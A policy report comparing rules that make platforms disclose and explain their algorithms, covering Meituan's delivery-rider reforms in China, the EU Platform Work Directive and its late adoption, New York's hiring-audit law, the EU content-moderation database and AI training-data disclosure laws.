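Riders who delivered late lost part of their pay, even if the restaurant had been slow. Meituan took four years to replace these fines, according to *骑手超时罚款退场！18家平台完成算法协商* (Zhao, 2026), a National Business Daily report based partly on information from the company.

| When | What Meituan disclosed | What it changed | Who was pressing for change |
|---|---|---|---|
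| 2021 | General accounts of delivery times and order assignment | Nothing about fines | The press and government ministries |
| 2022 | Star ratings to replace fines | Ended fines for some dedicated riders, in a pilot | Ministries, through guidelines |
| December 2024 | A points scheme for the city of Quanzhou | Replaced fines with points for casual riders there | The internet regulator, through a new campaign |
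| August 2025 | A promise to end all lateness fines by the end of the year | Extended the trials | The national union federation, through bargaining |
| November 2026 | Rules on dispatch, pricing and scores, as 17 other companies also did | Points in place of fines nationwide | The federation, with the labour ministry and party leadership behind it |

The campaign in the third row, which began in late 2024, targeted "typical problems" with platforms' algorithms. The market regulator in Fujian province, which includes Quanzhou, joined the campaign and concentrated on algorithms that harm platform workers. The regulator's own account, 福建省市场监管局's *关于省政协十三届四次会议第3021号提案的会办意见* (2026), describes talks at which Meituan's representatives and riders discussed algorithm rules, social insurance and regular consultation face to face. It reports 1,498 rest stations for riders, but does not report that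 officials found any algorithm unlawful or ordered any changes. The timing suggests that the campaign encouraged the Quanzhou trial, but Meituan had already been testing alternatives to fines for two years.

The Communist Party leads the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, the country's only legal union federation. By September 2025 the federation was bargaining with 15 platforms over their algorithms, and seven had signed agreements, according to Yi (2025), in *多家平台算法协议逐步取消“超时扣款”*. The seven that Yi names include Ele.me but not Meituan. On 26 November 2026 the federation announced that 18 platforms had signed, covering more than 25 million workers. It presented the end of lateness fines at Meituan and Taobao Shangou, Alibaba's delivery service, as one of the main results, although Meituan had promised this 15 months earlier.

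The federation may still have made a difference. Zhao reports that earlier reforms were mostly company pilots, which varied by city, and that companies feared losing out if they moved first. If one delivery app stops punishing lateness and its rival doesn't, customers may go to the faster one. An organisation with the state behind it can get both to commit without publishing any weights. Meituan's explanations in 2021 gave riders little to bargain with, and the fines ended after pressure from ministries, regulators and the federation. Riders in Spain had a stronger legal right to information but nobody who could press companies in this way.

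Riders can still lose money under the points system that replaced the fines. A Meituan rider who is late too often must take training or stop receiving orders for a while. Lu and Chen (2026) report in *抽成降了、超时免罚了、判责有人管了* that Taobao Shangou's casual riders start with 70 points and earn a bonus above 75. A late delivery takes off up to two points, so a rider with 76 could lose the bonus by being late once.

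Meituan told state radio that the new rule covers every type of rider nationwide, and that the system automatically adds time in more than 30 situations, such as a slow restaurant or a customer who can't be reached (中国宁波网's *商家出餐晚了 配送超时由谁担责？* (2026)). A rider could check this on a single order by comparing the deadline before and after the delay, but nobody outside the company can check how often the system adds the time.

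In some pilot cities, late deliveries rose by only about 0.8% and complaints fell by 12%, according to 中国宁波网's *算法治理落地！美团、淘宝闪购全面取消超时扣款* (2026). The article does not name the cities or the source of the figures. The figures also don't cover accidents, which caused the public anger in 2020.

### Limits on working hours

In February 2024 the labour ministry published guidelines on rest and pay, *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*. Companies must agree with a union or workers' representatives on the longest time a worker may take orders without a break and the longest working day; the ministry set no number of hours for either. When a worker reaches either limit, the app must suggest a rest and stop sending orders for a time.

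Working time includes time spent on orders and an agreed allowance for waiting, preparation and personal needs. When orders overlap, the shared time counts once. A rider who carries one order from 12:00 to 12:30 and another from 12:15 to 12:45 has worked 45 minutes, before the allowance.

Companies must also let workers look up their complete record of hours in the app. This is probably the most useful disclosure in the Chinese rules, because it records outcomes that riders can compare with their own notes. The record doesn't show a rider how long others work, and one app's limit on hours doesn't count time worked on another.

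Seven months after the guidelines came out, a rider in Hangzhou who had been working 18-hour days collapsed and died. In April 2026 the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council, China's cabinet, repeated the requirement to stop sending orders, giving it the party's highest authority. The document, dated October 2025, aims to have platforms' labour practices "progressively standardized" by 2027, according to a translation of its opening in Sinocism (2026), a newsletter on Chinese politics. There is little sign yet that hours have fallen. *当平台算法学会“商量”，奔跑者才更有尊严* (Wang Yubiao, 2026), a commentary in National Business Daily, lists long hours among the harder problems that later rounds of bargaining still have to settle.

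### What drivers and riders say

Most accounts of the reforms come from companies, the union federation and state media. The strongest independent evidence concerns drivers. Liu, Zhang and Zhou (2026) visited ride-hailing and taxi drivers in Beijing, Wuhan, Zibo and Wuhu for *新就业形态健康发展视域下平台劳动控制的政治经济学分析*. They found that ride-hailing drivers commonly "nurture the account", working to maintain the weight the platform gives it, but that their income does not keep pace with the effort. The researchers still call the algorithm a black box, four years after companies had to start publishing its basic principles.

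The study doesn't show whether delivery riders understood Meituan's explanations, and there seems to be no published survey that does. Two riders whom journalists interviewed in November 2026 were fairly positive. Luo Jiankang said he no longer panicked at red lights. Huang Lixiang felt calmer but said the change made little difference to him because he was usually on time. He wanted another five to ten minutes per order. Two riders are weak evidence about millions, but Huang's request suggests that ending the fines may not have given riders more time.

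Platforms continued to fine riders for other reasons. In October 2026 the magazine Caijing described a rider in Henan province, under the pseudonym Li Ming, who reached a shop that was open but not taking delivery orders (财经杂志's *困在算法里的8400万劳动者,将迎来权益保障新规* (2026)). He cancelled the order, and the platform fined him 50 yuan, about $7. It rejected his appeal because his evidence did not identify the shop.

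### Bargaining over algorithms and the draft rules of 2026

The bargaining follows a guide that the union federation, the labour ministry and two business associations issued in March 2026. The guide covers order allocation, pay and commission, hours and rest, delivery times and routes, and rewards and penalties. 法治日报's *拟推动18家重点平台召开协商会议* (2026) reports that each platform's workers must have at least five representatives. The company's union, guided by a higher union body, chooses them from workers who put themselves forward or whom unions recommend. One criterion is their "ideological and moral" character. If all 18 platforms had kept to the minimum, 90 people would have represented 25 million workers, or about one for every 280,000. The federation also held 68 meetings to hear workers' views.

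The party's April document requires platforms to negotiate over algorithms if a union asks, and to provide the information needed for the talks. That goes beyond the register, and beyond a Spanish works council's right to hear about rules the company has already chosen. Some terms of the agreements are specific enough to check. The courier company SF Express promised 30 days' notice of major changes that affect income, and T3, a ride-hailing company, promised to answer drivers' appeals within 72 hours. Others are harder to verify. Checking the freight platform Huolala's promise to cut its overall commission to about 9% would take records of many drivers' trips.

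Wang Yubiao notes that signing an agreement does not guarantee the rates and appeal decisions that riders see in the app. The agreements also leave out most of China's 84 million platform workers, many of whom work for smaller platforms or contractors. The federation plans a second round of local talks with branches and contractors.

On 8 October 2026 the labour ministry published draft measures that would turn much of this into binding rules for workers whom a company manages but who are not its employees. Comments closed on 8 November. According to *首部新就业形态保障规章征求意见，能否让骑手走出算法困境？* (Liu Man, 2026), Article 28 would require companies to explain to workers an algorithm's principles, purposes, main mechanisms and the factors that influence it. The 2022 provisions did not mention those factors. Companies would also have to exclude clearly abnormal data, and data from rule-breaking, from the standards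 they apply to everyone. This addresses the problem *Renwu* described, in which a rider who runs red lights can make an unsafe delivery time look achievable for others.

Under Article 29, a person would have to review the facts before a company stopped sending a worker orders, closed an account or demanded a large payment, except in urgent cases of public safety. *新华视点丨新就业形态劳动者权益保障新规回应哪些关切* (Zhang, 2026) reports that workers who object to decisions about pay, hours, ratings or accounts would get a reply from a person within 48 hours. Li Ming's 50-yuan fine would probably be too small to require a review beforehand. He could object afterward, but a person could reject his evidence for the same reason. Scholars whom Liu Man interviewed want the final text to set clearer standards for refusing orders and correcting distances, and want platforms to account for closed roads and suspended ferries.

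The draft puts the internet regulator, which already runs the register, in charge of supervising algorithms. On 2 December the union federation set up a 49-member expert committee, with lawyers, academics, union officials and experienced platform workers, to study algorithms and support the bargaining. 法治日报's *全国总工会成立平台劳动规则和算法协商专家委员会* (2026) reports that the worker members will monitor whether companies carry out the agreements. The article does not say whether they will have access to the companies' dispatch and pay records.

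## The EU Platform Work Directive and its late adoption by member states

China's draft measures would make platforms explain their algorithms to workers and have a person review serious decisions. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, requires member states to impose both duties and to make platforms consult workers' representatives before substantially changing the software. These duties apply to a platform only once a country has written them into its own law.

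The directive also makes it easier for couriers and drivers to prove that they are employees. If the facts indicate direction and control by the platform, as national law defines them, the law must presume that the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Most of the rules on algorithms protect self-employed people too, but only employees' representatives have the right to be consulted and to bring in an expert.

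### What platforms must put in writing

Article 9 requires platforms to produce a written document in clear and plain language. For software that makes decisions, it has to state:

- that the system is in use or on its way;
- what kinds of decision it takes or supports;
- which categories of data and main parameters it takes into account, their relative importance, and how a worker's personal data or behaviour influences the decisions;
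- the grounds for restricting, suspending or closing an account, refusing payment, or doing something equally harmful.

For software that monitors people, the document must explain what the software records, why, and who receives the data, including other companies in the same group. To comply, Foodinho would have had to trace its own app's data transfers.

These duties cover decisions that software makes or supports, so a platform can't avoid them by saying, as Uber did in Amsterdam, that an employee made the final decision.

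| Recipient | Which systems | Level of detail | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job applicants | Those used in recruitment | Concise | Before recruitment starts |
| Workers | Those that directly affect them | Concise, with full detail on request | By the first working day, before changes that affect their work, and on request |
| Workers' representatives | All relevant systems | Full | Before the platform uses a system, before such changes, and on request |
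| National authorities | All relevant systems | Full | On request |

Workers can get as much detail about the software as their representatives, but only if they know to ask. Representatives also receive the platform's data protection impact assessment without asking. Authorities get the document only if they ask for it, so the directive doesn't create anything like China's register.

Outside an investigation or a lawsuit, the directive doesn't entitle anyone to a record of every trip, which New York's regulator receives. Authorities and workers' representatives can ask for average hours and income, but not for data on the offers, scores or suspensions of all of a platform's workers.

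Under the directive, workers can get their own records, including ratings and reviews, and have the platform send them directly to a third party for free. The British drivers who pooled their Uber files did not have this option. A union in the EU could ask a few hundred members to have their records sent to the same analyst. This would probably help workers check a platform's claims more than the document required by Article 9 would.

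### How much detail "main parameters" requires

The directive doesn't define "main parameters". *When Disclosure Is Compulsory* cites a 2025 comparison by Rosin and Parviainen, who found that the directive gives broader transparency rights than the GDPR, the AI Act or the EU's rules for online marketplaces, but requires companies to disclose parameters and logic, not formulas. It also cites Veale and colleagues, who examined in 2023 how regulators should interpret and enforce the term "main parameters". Even if a company can keep its formula secret, it is unclear how many factors it must name and how precisely.

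Suppose a dispatch program uses 40 inputs. Proximity to the restaurant accounts for 30% of the result, and the other 39 account for 70%, with none above 3%. A company that counts only inputs above 5% as "main" parameters would disclose one and leave most of the decision unexplained. "Relative importance" is just as vague, since it could mean percentages or only a ranking, like the one that left courier X unable to check the lost order.

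The best argument for more detail is that companies must explain how a worker's behaviour influences decisions. A court could reasonably find that neither the words "acceptance rate" nor Glovo's four weights in Florence meet this requirement. Workers can request the detailed version, so a company's argument that it owes them only a concise document would be a weak excuse for leaving the definitions out altogether.

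Platforms that treat their couriers as self-employed have another reason to disclose as little as possible. Under Article 4, the use of automated systems to organise work is one of the facts that help determine whether someone is an employee. A company that explains exactly how couriers lose weekend slots for refusing orders also supplies evidence that it controls them. The British drivers who sued Uber and Ola in Amsterdam wanted information about the software partly to show such control.

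### Suspensions, explanations and appeals

The directive requires a person to make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account. It makes no exception for short blocks, so Italy's new rule allowing automatic 72-hour blocks could face a challenge. Platforms must give workers written reasons by the day a suspension takes effect, and workers can ask for an explanation of any other decision made or supported by software. The platform must name a contact person with the training and authority to discuss the decision.

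Mistakes seem common enough to make these rights worth having. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared, so roughly one in seven of all the workers surveyed had lost access without doing anything wrong.

A worker who asks for a review must get a substantiated written reply within two weeks. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it within two weeks of adopting it, or pay compensation if it can't be corrected. The deadline for correcting a decision can therefore pass before the reply is due. If a platform suspends a courier on 1 March and the courier asks for a review on 10 March, the platform has until 24 March to reply, but its deadline for correcting the decision was 15 March. National laws would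 do better to count both periods from the request for review.

The rights to an explanation and a review don't extend to "business users" under the EU's 2019 rules for online marketplaces, meaning self-employed people who offer services to consumers through such a marketplace. Some ride-hailing drivers may fall into this group. Business users would still benefit from the rule that a person must decide on suspensions.

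Platforms must also evaluate, at least every two years, how individual decisions affect workers, including whether they treat people equally, and must involve workers' representatives. If an evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, the platform must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the software or dropping it. This is the closest the directive comes to checking outcomes. An evaluation might show, for example, that the software gives fewer orders to couriers who refuse work on a religious holiday. But the platform analyses its own records and only has to give representatives "information on the evaluation", so they may be unable to check the result.

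The directive also bans some uses of automated monitoring and decision-making systems, and these bans don't depend on anyone reading a document. Platforms may not use the systems to collect personal data while people are off duty, process their private conversations, or predict whether they will join a union or take collective action. The first ban would have covered Foodinho's off-duty tracking.

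### Experts for workers' representatives

Platforms must consult employees' representatives on decisions likely to introduce automated systems or substantially change their use. Under the older EU rules that apply here, consultation means an exchange of views and a dialogue, so representatives can object but can't veto the decision. If there are no representatives, the platform must inform the workers directly in writing.

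Article 13 lets workers' representatives choose an expert to help them, because representatives who have never analysed dispatch software will struggle to object to it effectively. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay for the expert, provided the cost is proportionate.

Germany has had a similar rule since June 2021. When a works council has to assess the introduction or use of AI, the law now treats an expert as necessary, whereas before the council had to justify the need. Employers of any size must pay for the expert, but the two sides still have to agree on the choice of expert and the cost, so a reluctant employer can cause delays. The German rule covers only AI, while the directive covers any automated system that makes significant decisions about workers. A company could argue that the German rule doesn't apply to a simple weighted sum, like the one in the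 invented delivery app, because it isn't AI.

Figures on what unions spend on such experts are scarce, but the staffing and funding of the main studies of platform records suggest that few unions could do this work alone. University researchers analysed the trip records from Britain and Colorado, and the EU funded the study of Spanish workers' data requests. If an analyst charged €800 a day, a 15-day examination would cost €12,000.

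The expert that workers' representatives can request under the directive may still have too little to work with. The right applies to consultations about new or changed software, and doesn't clearly cover a long-standing system that workers suspect is unfair. Member states may decide how often representatives can request an expert. The directive also gives the expert no separate right to data, so a statistician could spend most of the paid time reading a description of the software. The money would be better spent if workers also transferred their own records to the expert.

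The threshold could also leave out some of the largest fleets. A platform with 5,000 self-employed couriers and 200 office staff might argue that it has only 200 workers. Representatives of self-employed people can receive the detailed information and request reviews, but only to protect their members' personal data. They have no right to consultation or an expert.

### Fines and access to evidence

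Data protection authorities enforce Articles 7 to 11, which include the disclosure duties, where personal data are concerned. They can fine a platform up to the GDPR's limit of €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Member states set their own penalties for other breaches, including failure to consult worker representatives or pay for their expert. The directive requires penalties to deter breaches and reflect the number of workers affected. Spain's current maximum of €7,500 would hardly meet that standard for a platform with a large fleet.

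Under the directive, courts must be able to order a platform to disclose relevant evidence, even if it is confidential, while protecting its confidentiality. This power would cover a fraud threshold like the one Uber withheld in Amsterdam.

The directive also addresses the fear of retaliation that discouraged Spanish workers from requesting their data. It forbids platforms from dismissing people for using their rights. If a worker shows facts that suggest retaliation, the platform generally has to prove another reason for the dismissal. Platforms must also give workers a private way to contact each other and their representatives, which should make it easier to recruit volunteers for projects of this kind.

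### When a courier works for a subcontractor

Bronowicka and Kocher (2026), in *Employees without Employers*, call subcontracting a structural problem in German food delivery. The Bundesrat, the chamber that represents Germany's states, has suggested requiring platforms to employ their couriers directly. Bronowicka and Kocher agree that a ban on subcontracted labour would help.

The directive covers subcontracted couriers. People who work for an intermediary must have the same level of protection as those with a direct contract, and Article 9 obliges the platform to inform both groups. Governments must set up ways to ensure this, including, where appropriate, joint liability for the platform and the intermediary.

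Joint liability works well for unpaid wages, because either company can pay them. It does less for a courier who wants to know why the orders stopped, because only the platform can explain its software. A subcontractor's works council would be consulting an employer that can't change the algorithm. The same split between employer and platform already affects Spanish ride-hailing drivers.

The expert rule is especially easy to weaken in this way. Suppose 3,000 couriers deliver for one platform but work for 20 subcontractors with 150 employees each. No subcontractor exceeds the 250-worker threshold, so the platform must pay for an expert only if national law counts the subcontractors' employees as its own. Governments should therefore state explicitly that these employees count.

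Platforms must tell authorities and representatives which intermediaries they use, so a union can find out who employs the couriers it wants to organise. The European Commission must review the directive by 2 December 2029 and look specifically at the effect of intermediaries.

### Four countries out of 27

*Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026) reports that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline of 2 December 2026. Simet and Bacciarelli counted three countries the day before the deadline, not including Lithuania. Lithuania's parliament approved its changes on 1 December by 93 votes to 3, with 10 abstentions (ELTA, *Seimas pritarė siūlymams, kaip gerinti darbo platformose sąlygas*), but they apply only from January (15min, *Nuo sausio*).

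| Country | Position at the deadline |
|---|---|
| Estonia, Italy, Lithuania, Slovakia | New laws adopted |
| Malta, Cyprus | Older laws that give platform workers employment status |
| Bulgaria, Czechia, Sweden | Parts of the directive already in place |
| Spain | Deadline missed, though the 2021 Rider Law covers part of the same ground |
| France | Law still in preparation; the labour minister had said it would be late |
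| Germany, Denmark | No published draft |

Haász reports that about ten other states had finished consultations or published work plans. Under EU law, people can sometimes rely on a directive against a government that hasn't implemented it, but generally not against a private company. A courier in Berlin therefore can't sue a delivery platform for breaching Article 9, although German courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive where they can.

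The Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can take late countries to the EU's Court of Justice, but this is slow. In 2025, more than three years after the deadline for implementing a directive on whistleblowers, the court fined Germany €34 million for its delay.

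Stawiska reports that unions also fear some governments will use the new legislation to weaken existing labour law. The directive forbids governments from using it as a reason to reduce workers' current protection, but a government could cut protection at the same time and give a different reason.

Among the countries that adopted the directive on time, Lithuania gives workers the right to an explanation and a review of any automated decision, with a deadline for the platform's reply, according to Angeloska's *Skaitmeninių platformų darbuotojams* (2026), on the Social Democratic party's website. Teraz.sk's *Podmienky práce pre digitálne platformy sa sprísnia* (2026) reports stricter conditions for platforms in Slovakia and more protection for the people who work through them.

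A labour lawyer in Logistikauudised's *Tööõiguse ekspert* (2026) says Estonia's new law reduces the power of algorithms over couriers and drivers. But Bolt, a ride-hailing and delivery company, and Wolt, a delivery company, had expected to carry on much as before, according to Деловые ведомости's *Новые требования к платформам не пугают Bolt и Wolt* (2026). The economics ministry also expected no significant effect on their business models. In ERR's *Bolt*, the ministry's adviser Johann Vootele Mäevere said that workers would first have to want employment contracts, and that a court or labour dispute committee would then decide each case. His comments concern employment status, so the duty to explain decisions could still matter to couriers who remain self-employed.

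There is no evidence yet of the directive's effects on anyone's pay, access to work or ability to challenge a decision. Most countries have no new law to study, and the four that do have barely begun to apply theirs. The Manhattan simulation doesn't provide this evidence, because its drivers were language models and its platform was invented.

Measuring the laws' effects will require data from before they take effect. In the 23 late countries, authorities still have time to ask platforms how many accounts they suspend, how many workers appeal and how often the platform reverses its decision. Without those figures, it will be hard to tell in the 2029 review whether requiring human decisions and written reasons has reduced mistakes.

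### The ILO convention and Karnataka's law

In June 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency that sets labour standards, adopted Convention No. 193, its first on platform work. *The Algorithmic-Human Manager* (Kumar and Narayanan, 2026), a study of Indian gig work, reproduces ILO definitions that include the use of automated decision-making in what makes a company a digital labour platform, and that cover workers regardless of employment status. Proposals for the treaty included duties to tell workers about automated systems and to have a person review decisions that affect their working conditions or access to work.

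Simet and Bacciarelli want governments to ratify the convention as a global minimum standard. It will bind only countries that ratify it. ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, so it can't yet be in force.

The Indian state of Karnataka passed the Platform Based Gig Workers (Social Security and Welfare) Act in 2025. Like laws and bills in other Indian states, it combines registration and social security contributions with rules on algorithms, grievances and termination. Platforms must tell workers, in simple language, how to request information about the automated systems that affect their working conditions, including fares, earnings and customer feedback. They must normally give 14 days' notice and written reasons before ending a worker's contract, which gives the worker time to object or look for other work. The EU directive requires written reasons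 only by the day the decision takes effect.

Article 9 of the directive requires platforms to give workers the main information without being asked, but in Karnataka workers have to request it, and many may not realise there is anything to request. Kumar and Narayanan interviewed 16 Indian gig workers and 21 other people in the industry. The workers received their orders, pay and incentives through an app, but generally believed that people in the company made the decisions. A courier who thinks a manager gives favourites the best orders will probably complain about the manager and may never ask how the software works.

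## Disclosure rules for hiring software, content moderation and AI training data

Like the Indian couriers, a job applicant rejected by software may never learn that software was involved. New York City passed Local Law 144 in December 2021 partly to change this. Researchers and auditors have since examined the results of this law and two other disclosure rules outside platform work. One requires online platforms to give reasons for restricting content, and the other requires AI developers to summarise their training data.

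### Bias audits of hiring software

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that scores or sorts job candidates, such as a program that ranks CVs. According to N'dure's *NYC Local Law 144*, an employer that uses such a tool on city residents must commission an independent bias audit every year, post a summary of it on its website and give candidates at least 10 business days' notice. The city has enforced the law since 5 July 2023, with penalties starting at $500.

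The audits report outcomes, which makes them potentially more useful than a list of parameters. The central figure is the impact ratio:

$$\text{impact ratio} = \frac{\text{share of the group that the software selects}}{\text{share of the most selected group that it selects}}$$

People can compare a hiring program's results for men and women without understanding how the program works. If it passes 100 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women on to an interview, the rates are 50% and 37.5%, so the ratio of the women's rate to the men's is 0.75. Lawyers in American discrimination cases often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

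However, the result depends on choices that the law leaves open. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that an audit may exclude historical data, such as a particular period, if the summary discloses this. If the program selected 30 of 100 women in the first half of the year, 45 of 100 in the second, and 50 of 100 men each time, an audit of the second half alone would report 0.9. The rules also let auditors decide how to examine the software and interpret the results. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) collected audits done under the law and list the reliability of the data and the coverage of demographic groups among the unsolved problems. They work for a company that sells auditing software, so they have an interest in stricter rules but also detailed knowledge of the current ones.

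### Why a missing audit proves so little

For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Mika Muenster and colleagues, including a class of students, searched employers' websites for the audits and notices that the law requires. They could count the postings, but could not assume that employers without any were violating the law.

Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers them, and it applies only if the software substantially assists or replaces human judgment. When an employer's website shows no audit, an applicant can't tell whether the employer doesn't use such software, uses it but has concluded that its recruiters make the real decisions, much as Uber argued about its fraud team, or is breaking the law.

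The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection can investigate, but it has done so poorly. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit that called its enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for companies, reports that the comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one among the same companies. These figures are weak evidence of how common violations are across the city, because the sample is small and the 17 instances are only potential violations.

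The department also relied heavily on complaints. According to the comptroller's newsletter, which 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted, the department had particular trouble identifying violations when employers disclosed nothing, and applicants often did not know that AI had screened them. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department handled complaints inconsistently and did little proactive enforcement. The department has agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

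For many applicants, Local Law 144 failed at the first of the five steps, since no information reached them. Where an employer did post an audit, readers could understand the ratios but could not check them without the applicants' records, which the law doesn't require employers to publish. A simple improvement would be to require employers that use hiring software but believe the law doesn't apply to them to post an explanation. An employer that posted nothing would then be claiming to use no such software, which an inspector could easily check.

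The EU, by contrast, classes tools for recruiting and managing workers, such as CV-sorting software, as high-risk under its AI Act, the main European law on artificial intelligence (European Commission, *AI Act*). It changed the timetable for the duties on high-risk systems in a 2026 package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI, according to Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* (2026).

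### Billions of reasons for restricting content

New York's employers could stay silent without anyone noticing. It is much harder for online platforms to do so under the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to give users a reason whenever they restrict content and to send a copy of that "statement of reasons" to a public database.

In early September 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over the previous 180 days, or about 245 a second. Platforms reported 43% of the decisions as fully automated. Most of the statements have little to do with political speech. Kieran Maynard's *DSA Transparency Database*, a website that reorganises the same data, shows that a few marketplaces dominate the total. Google Shopping's product listings alone account for hundreds of millions of statements a month.

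Each statement in the EU database follows a fixed form with 35 fields. The most informative field is a category, which the platform must choose from a list of 17 that includes three catch-alls. The form leaves out the content itself to protect privacy, so a reader can't judge whether a platform was right to remove a post. New York's ride-hailing records, by contrast, include the distance, time and pay needed to recalculate a driver's minimum pay.

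### Vague and contradictory entries

Most of the reasons are also very general. *Automated Transparency* (2024) estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cited the platform's own terms and conditions rather than a law. In the September 2026 figures, the most common category was still "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions".

Ranucci, Leijten and Graus argue in *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) that the form is partly to blame. A marketplace that takes down an advertisement for a banned knife could file it under unsafe or prohibited products, or under "other violation", which has a subcategory for goods that the platform doesn't allow. Both answers are true, because anything a platform prohibits also violates its terms. The form has no rule for choosing between them, so a company that wants to say as little as possible can pick the vaguer one without filing anything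 false.

The researchers also used a language model to compare the 17 categories with 447 policy documents from 31 large services. It found the catch-all category in the terms of every service, but matched Wikipedia's rules to only two of the 14 specific categories. This evidence is weaker than the overlap in the form, which any reader can see. When one of the researchers labelled 75 passages by hand, only about 30% of the model's labels agreed with hers, and no one else checked them.

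Some database entries contradict the periodic reports of overall totals that platforms must also publish. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) summarises earlier studies which found that Facebook, Instagram and X described heavy use of fully automated moderation in those reports but did not mark the corresponding entries as fully automated. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) notes that Snapchat recorded notices from "Trusted Flaggers", organisations with official status under the Act, before the EU had given anyone that status. Snapchat seems to have confused them with its own programme of the same name.

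### What the standard format made possible

Researchers could find these contradictions because every platform fills in the same form. Since July 2025 the Commission has also required a common template for the periodic reports, so a program can now compare the two sources. Trujillo and his co-authors did this for the eight largest social media platforms, using all 630 million statements the platforms filed in the second half of 2025. Every platform had problems with formatting, timeliness, consistency and completeness.

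Their check of user numbers is a good example. A platform's number of monthly users in the EU determines whether it must follow the strictest rules. YouTube reported 47 million for the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents, 8.5 million businesses and about two million foreign tourists in an average month. Even if all of these had used YouTube, the total would be 28.5 million, and the reported figure is 1.65 times that. Google, YouTube's parent company, blames a lack of precise guidance from the Commission and the difficulty of recognising one person on several devices. However, the figures were for signed-in users, whom it should be able to count more easily.

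That check worked because the population figures came from outside the company. The database and the periodic reports both come from the platform, so a match between them would prove only that the company had been consistent.

The standard form also allows comparisons between companies. Ranucci and her co-authors cite a study that found TikTok takes nearly 350 times as many moderation actions per user as X. The standard form makes the data easier to examine, too. Maynard's site uses free software from the Commission to condense about four terabytes of data into monthly totals for the 60 largest platforms.

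It is much harder to tell whether platforms did what they had promised. *When Transparency Falls Short* (Tessa, Shahi and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.58 billion statements from March to October 2024, a period that included the European Parliament elections in June. Facebook, Instagram and YouTube had described more election measures in their risk reports than the other platforms had. The researchers found no significant change in moderation around the vote. That could mean that the platforms changed very little, or that the form hid the change, for instance if a platform filed election hoaxes under "other violation" instead of its category for harm to civic debate and elections. The records don't show which explanation is right, and a missing bias audit is similarly ambiguous.

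Researchers therefore reached the third step, checking, but mostly by comparing companies' statements with each other. Their criticism of such problems helped lead the Commission to introduce its common templates. There is no comparable evidence that platforms changed what they remove. When a platform removes a post, its statement to the user often gives no reason beyond a breach of the platform's terms.

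### California's training data law

Billions of detailed records are of limited use without the content they describe. Developers of AI models, by contrast, must describe a vast body of text, images and video in a few pages.

California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the law firm Goodwin (2026), it requires developers of generative AI systems to post a "high-level summary" of their training data for the public on their websites. The summary must cover 12 kinds of information, and the requirement applies to any system made available since January 2022.

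*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) traces how legislators weakened California's AB 2013. The bill's supporters said that Californians could not make informed choices about AI products without knowing what data had gone into them. After opponents objected on grounds of feasibility and trade secrets, legislators reduced the required "description" to a "high-level summary". They later let companies give general ranges for the number of data points, and exempted some uses, such as operating aircraft. The law never defines "high-level", according to Crowell & Moring's *California's AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025), and it sets no specific penalty, according to Davis+Gilbert, another law firm.

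OpenAI, Anthropic and Google nevertheless published their summaries on time. OpenAI's is short and lists sources such as publicly available data, data from partners, and material from users and human trainers. Google uses one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube to its Gemini models, and acknowledges that the data may include copyrighted material and personal information. Anthropic's is the most detailed. Shen and colleagues conclude that none is specific enough to protect copyright or personal data.

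A novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her book can't tell from a disclosure that mentions only "publicly available data". She needs what Shen and colleagues call membership access, the ability to submit a document and get a yes or no answer on whether it was in the training data. She can't reliably find out by questioning the model, because it may have learned from her book and never repeat a line of it, and language models can also produce a passage word for word without having seen it in that form.

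xAI, which develops the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 29 December 2025. Like Uber in Colorado, it argued that the state was forcing it to speak, and it added that the law would take its trade secrets without compensation. Its complaint calls AB 2013 a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". That is difficult to believe of a law that OpenAI could satisfy with a few general paragraphs, although the 12 categories could require much more if a court read them strictly. xAI's other argument is better. It says that the law never makes clear how the information would help consumers. Shen and colleagues, who want more disclosure, have the same complaint.

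### Europe's template and its missing summaries

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose AI models, which can perform many different tasks, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) provides a form for this. According to Slaughter and May, developers must publish the summary by the time they put the model on the EU market, but they can say less about data that they license. Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticises the form for accepting broad ranges for dataset sizes instead of the exact figures the organisation had proposed.

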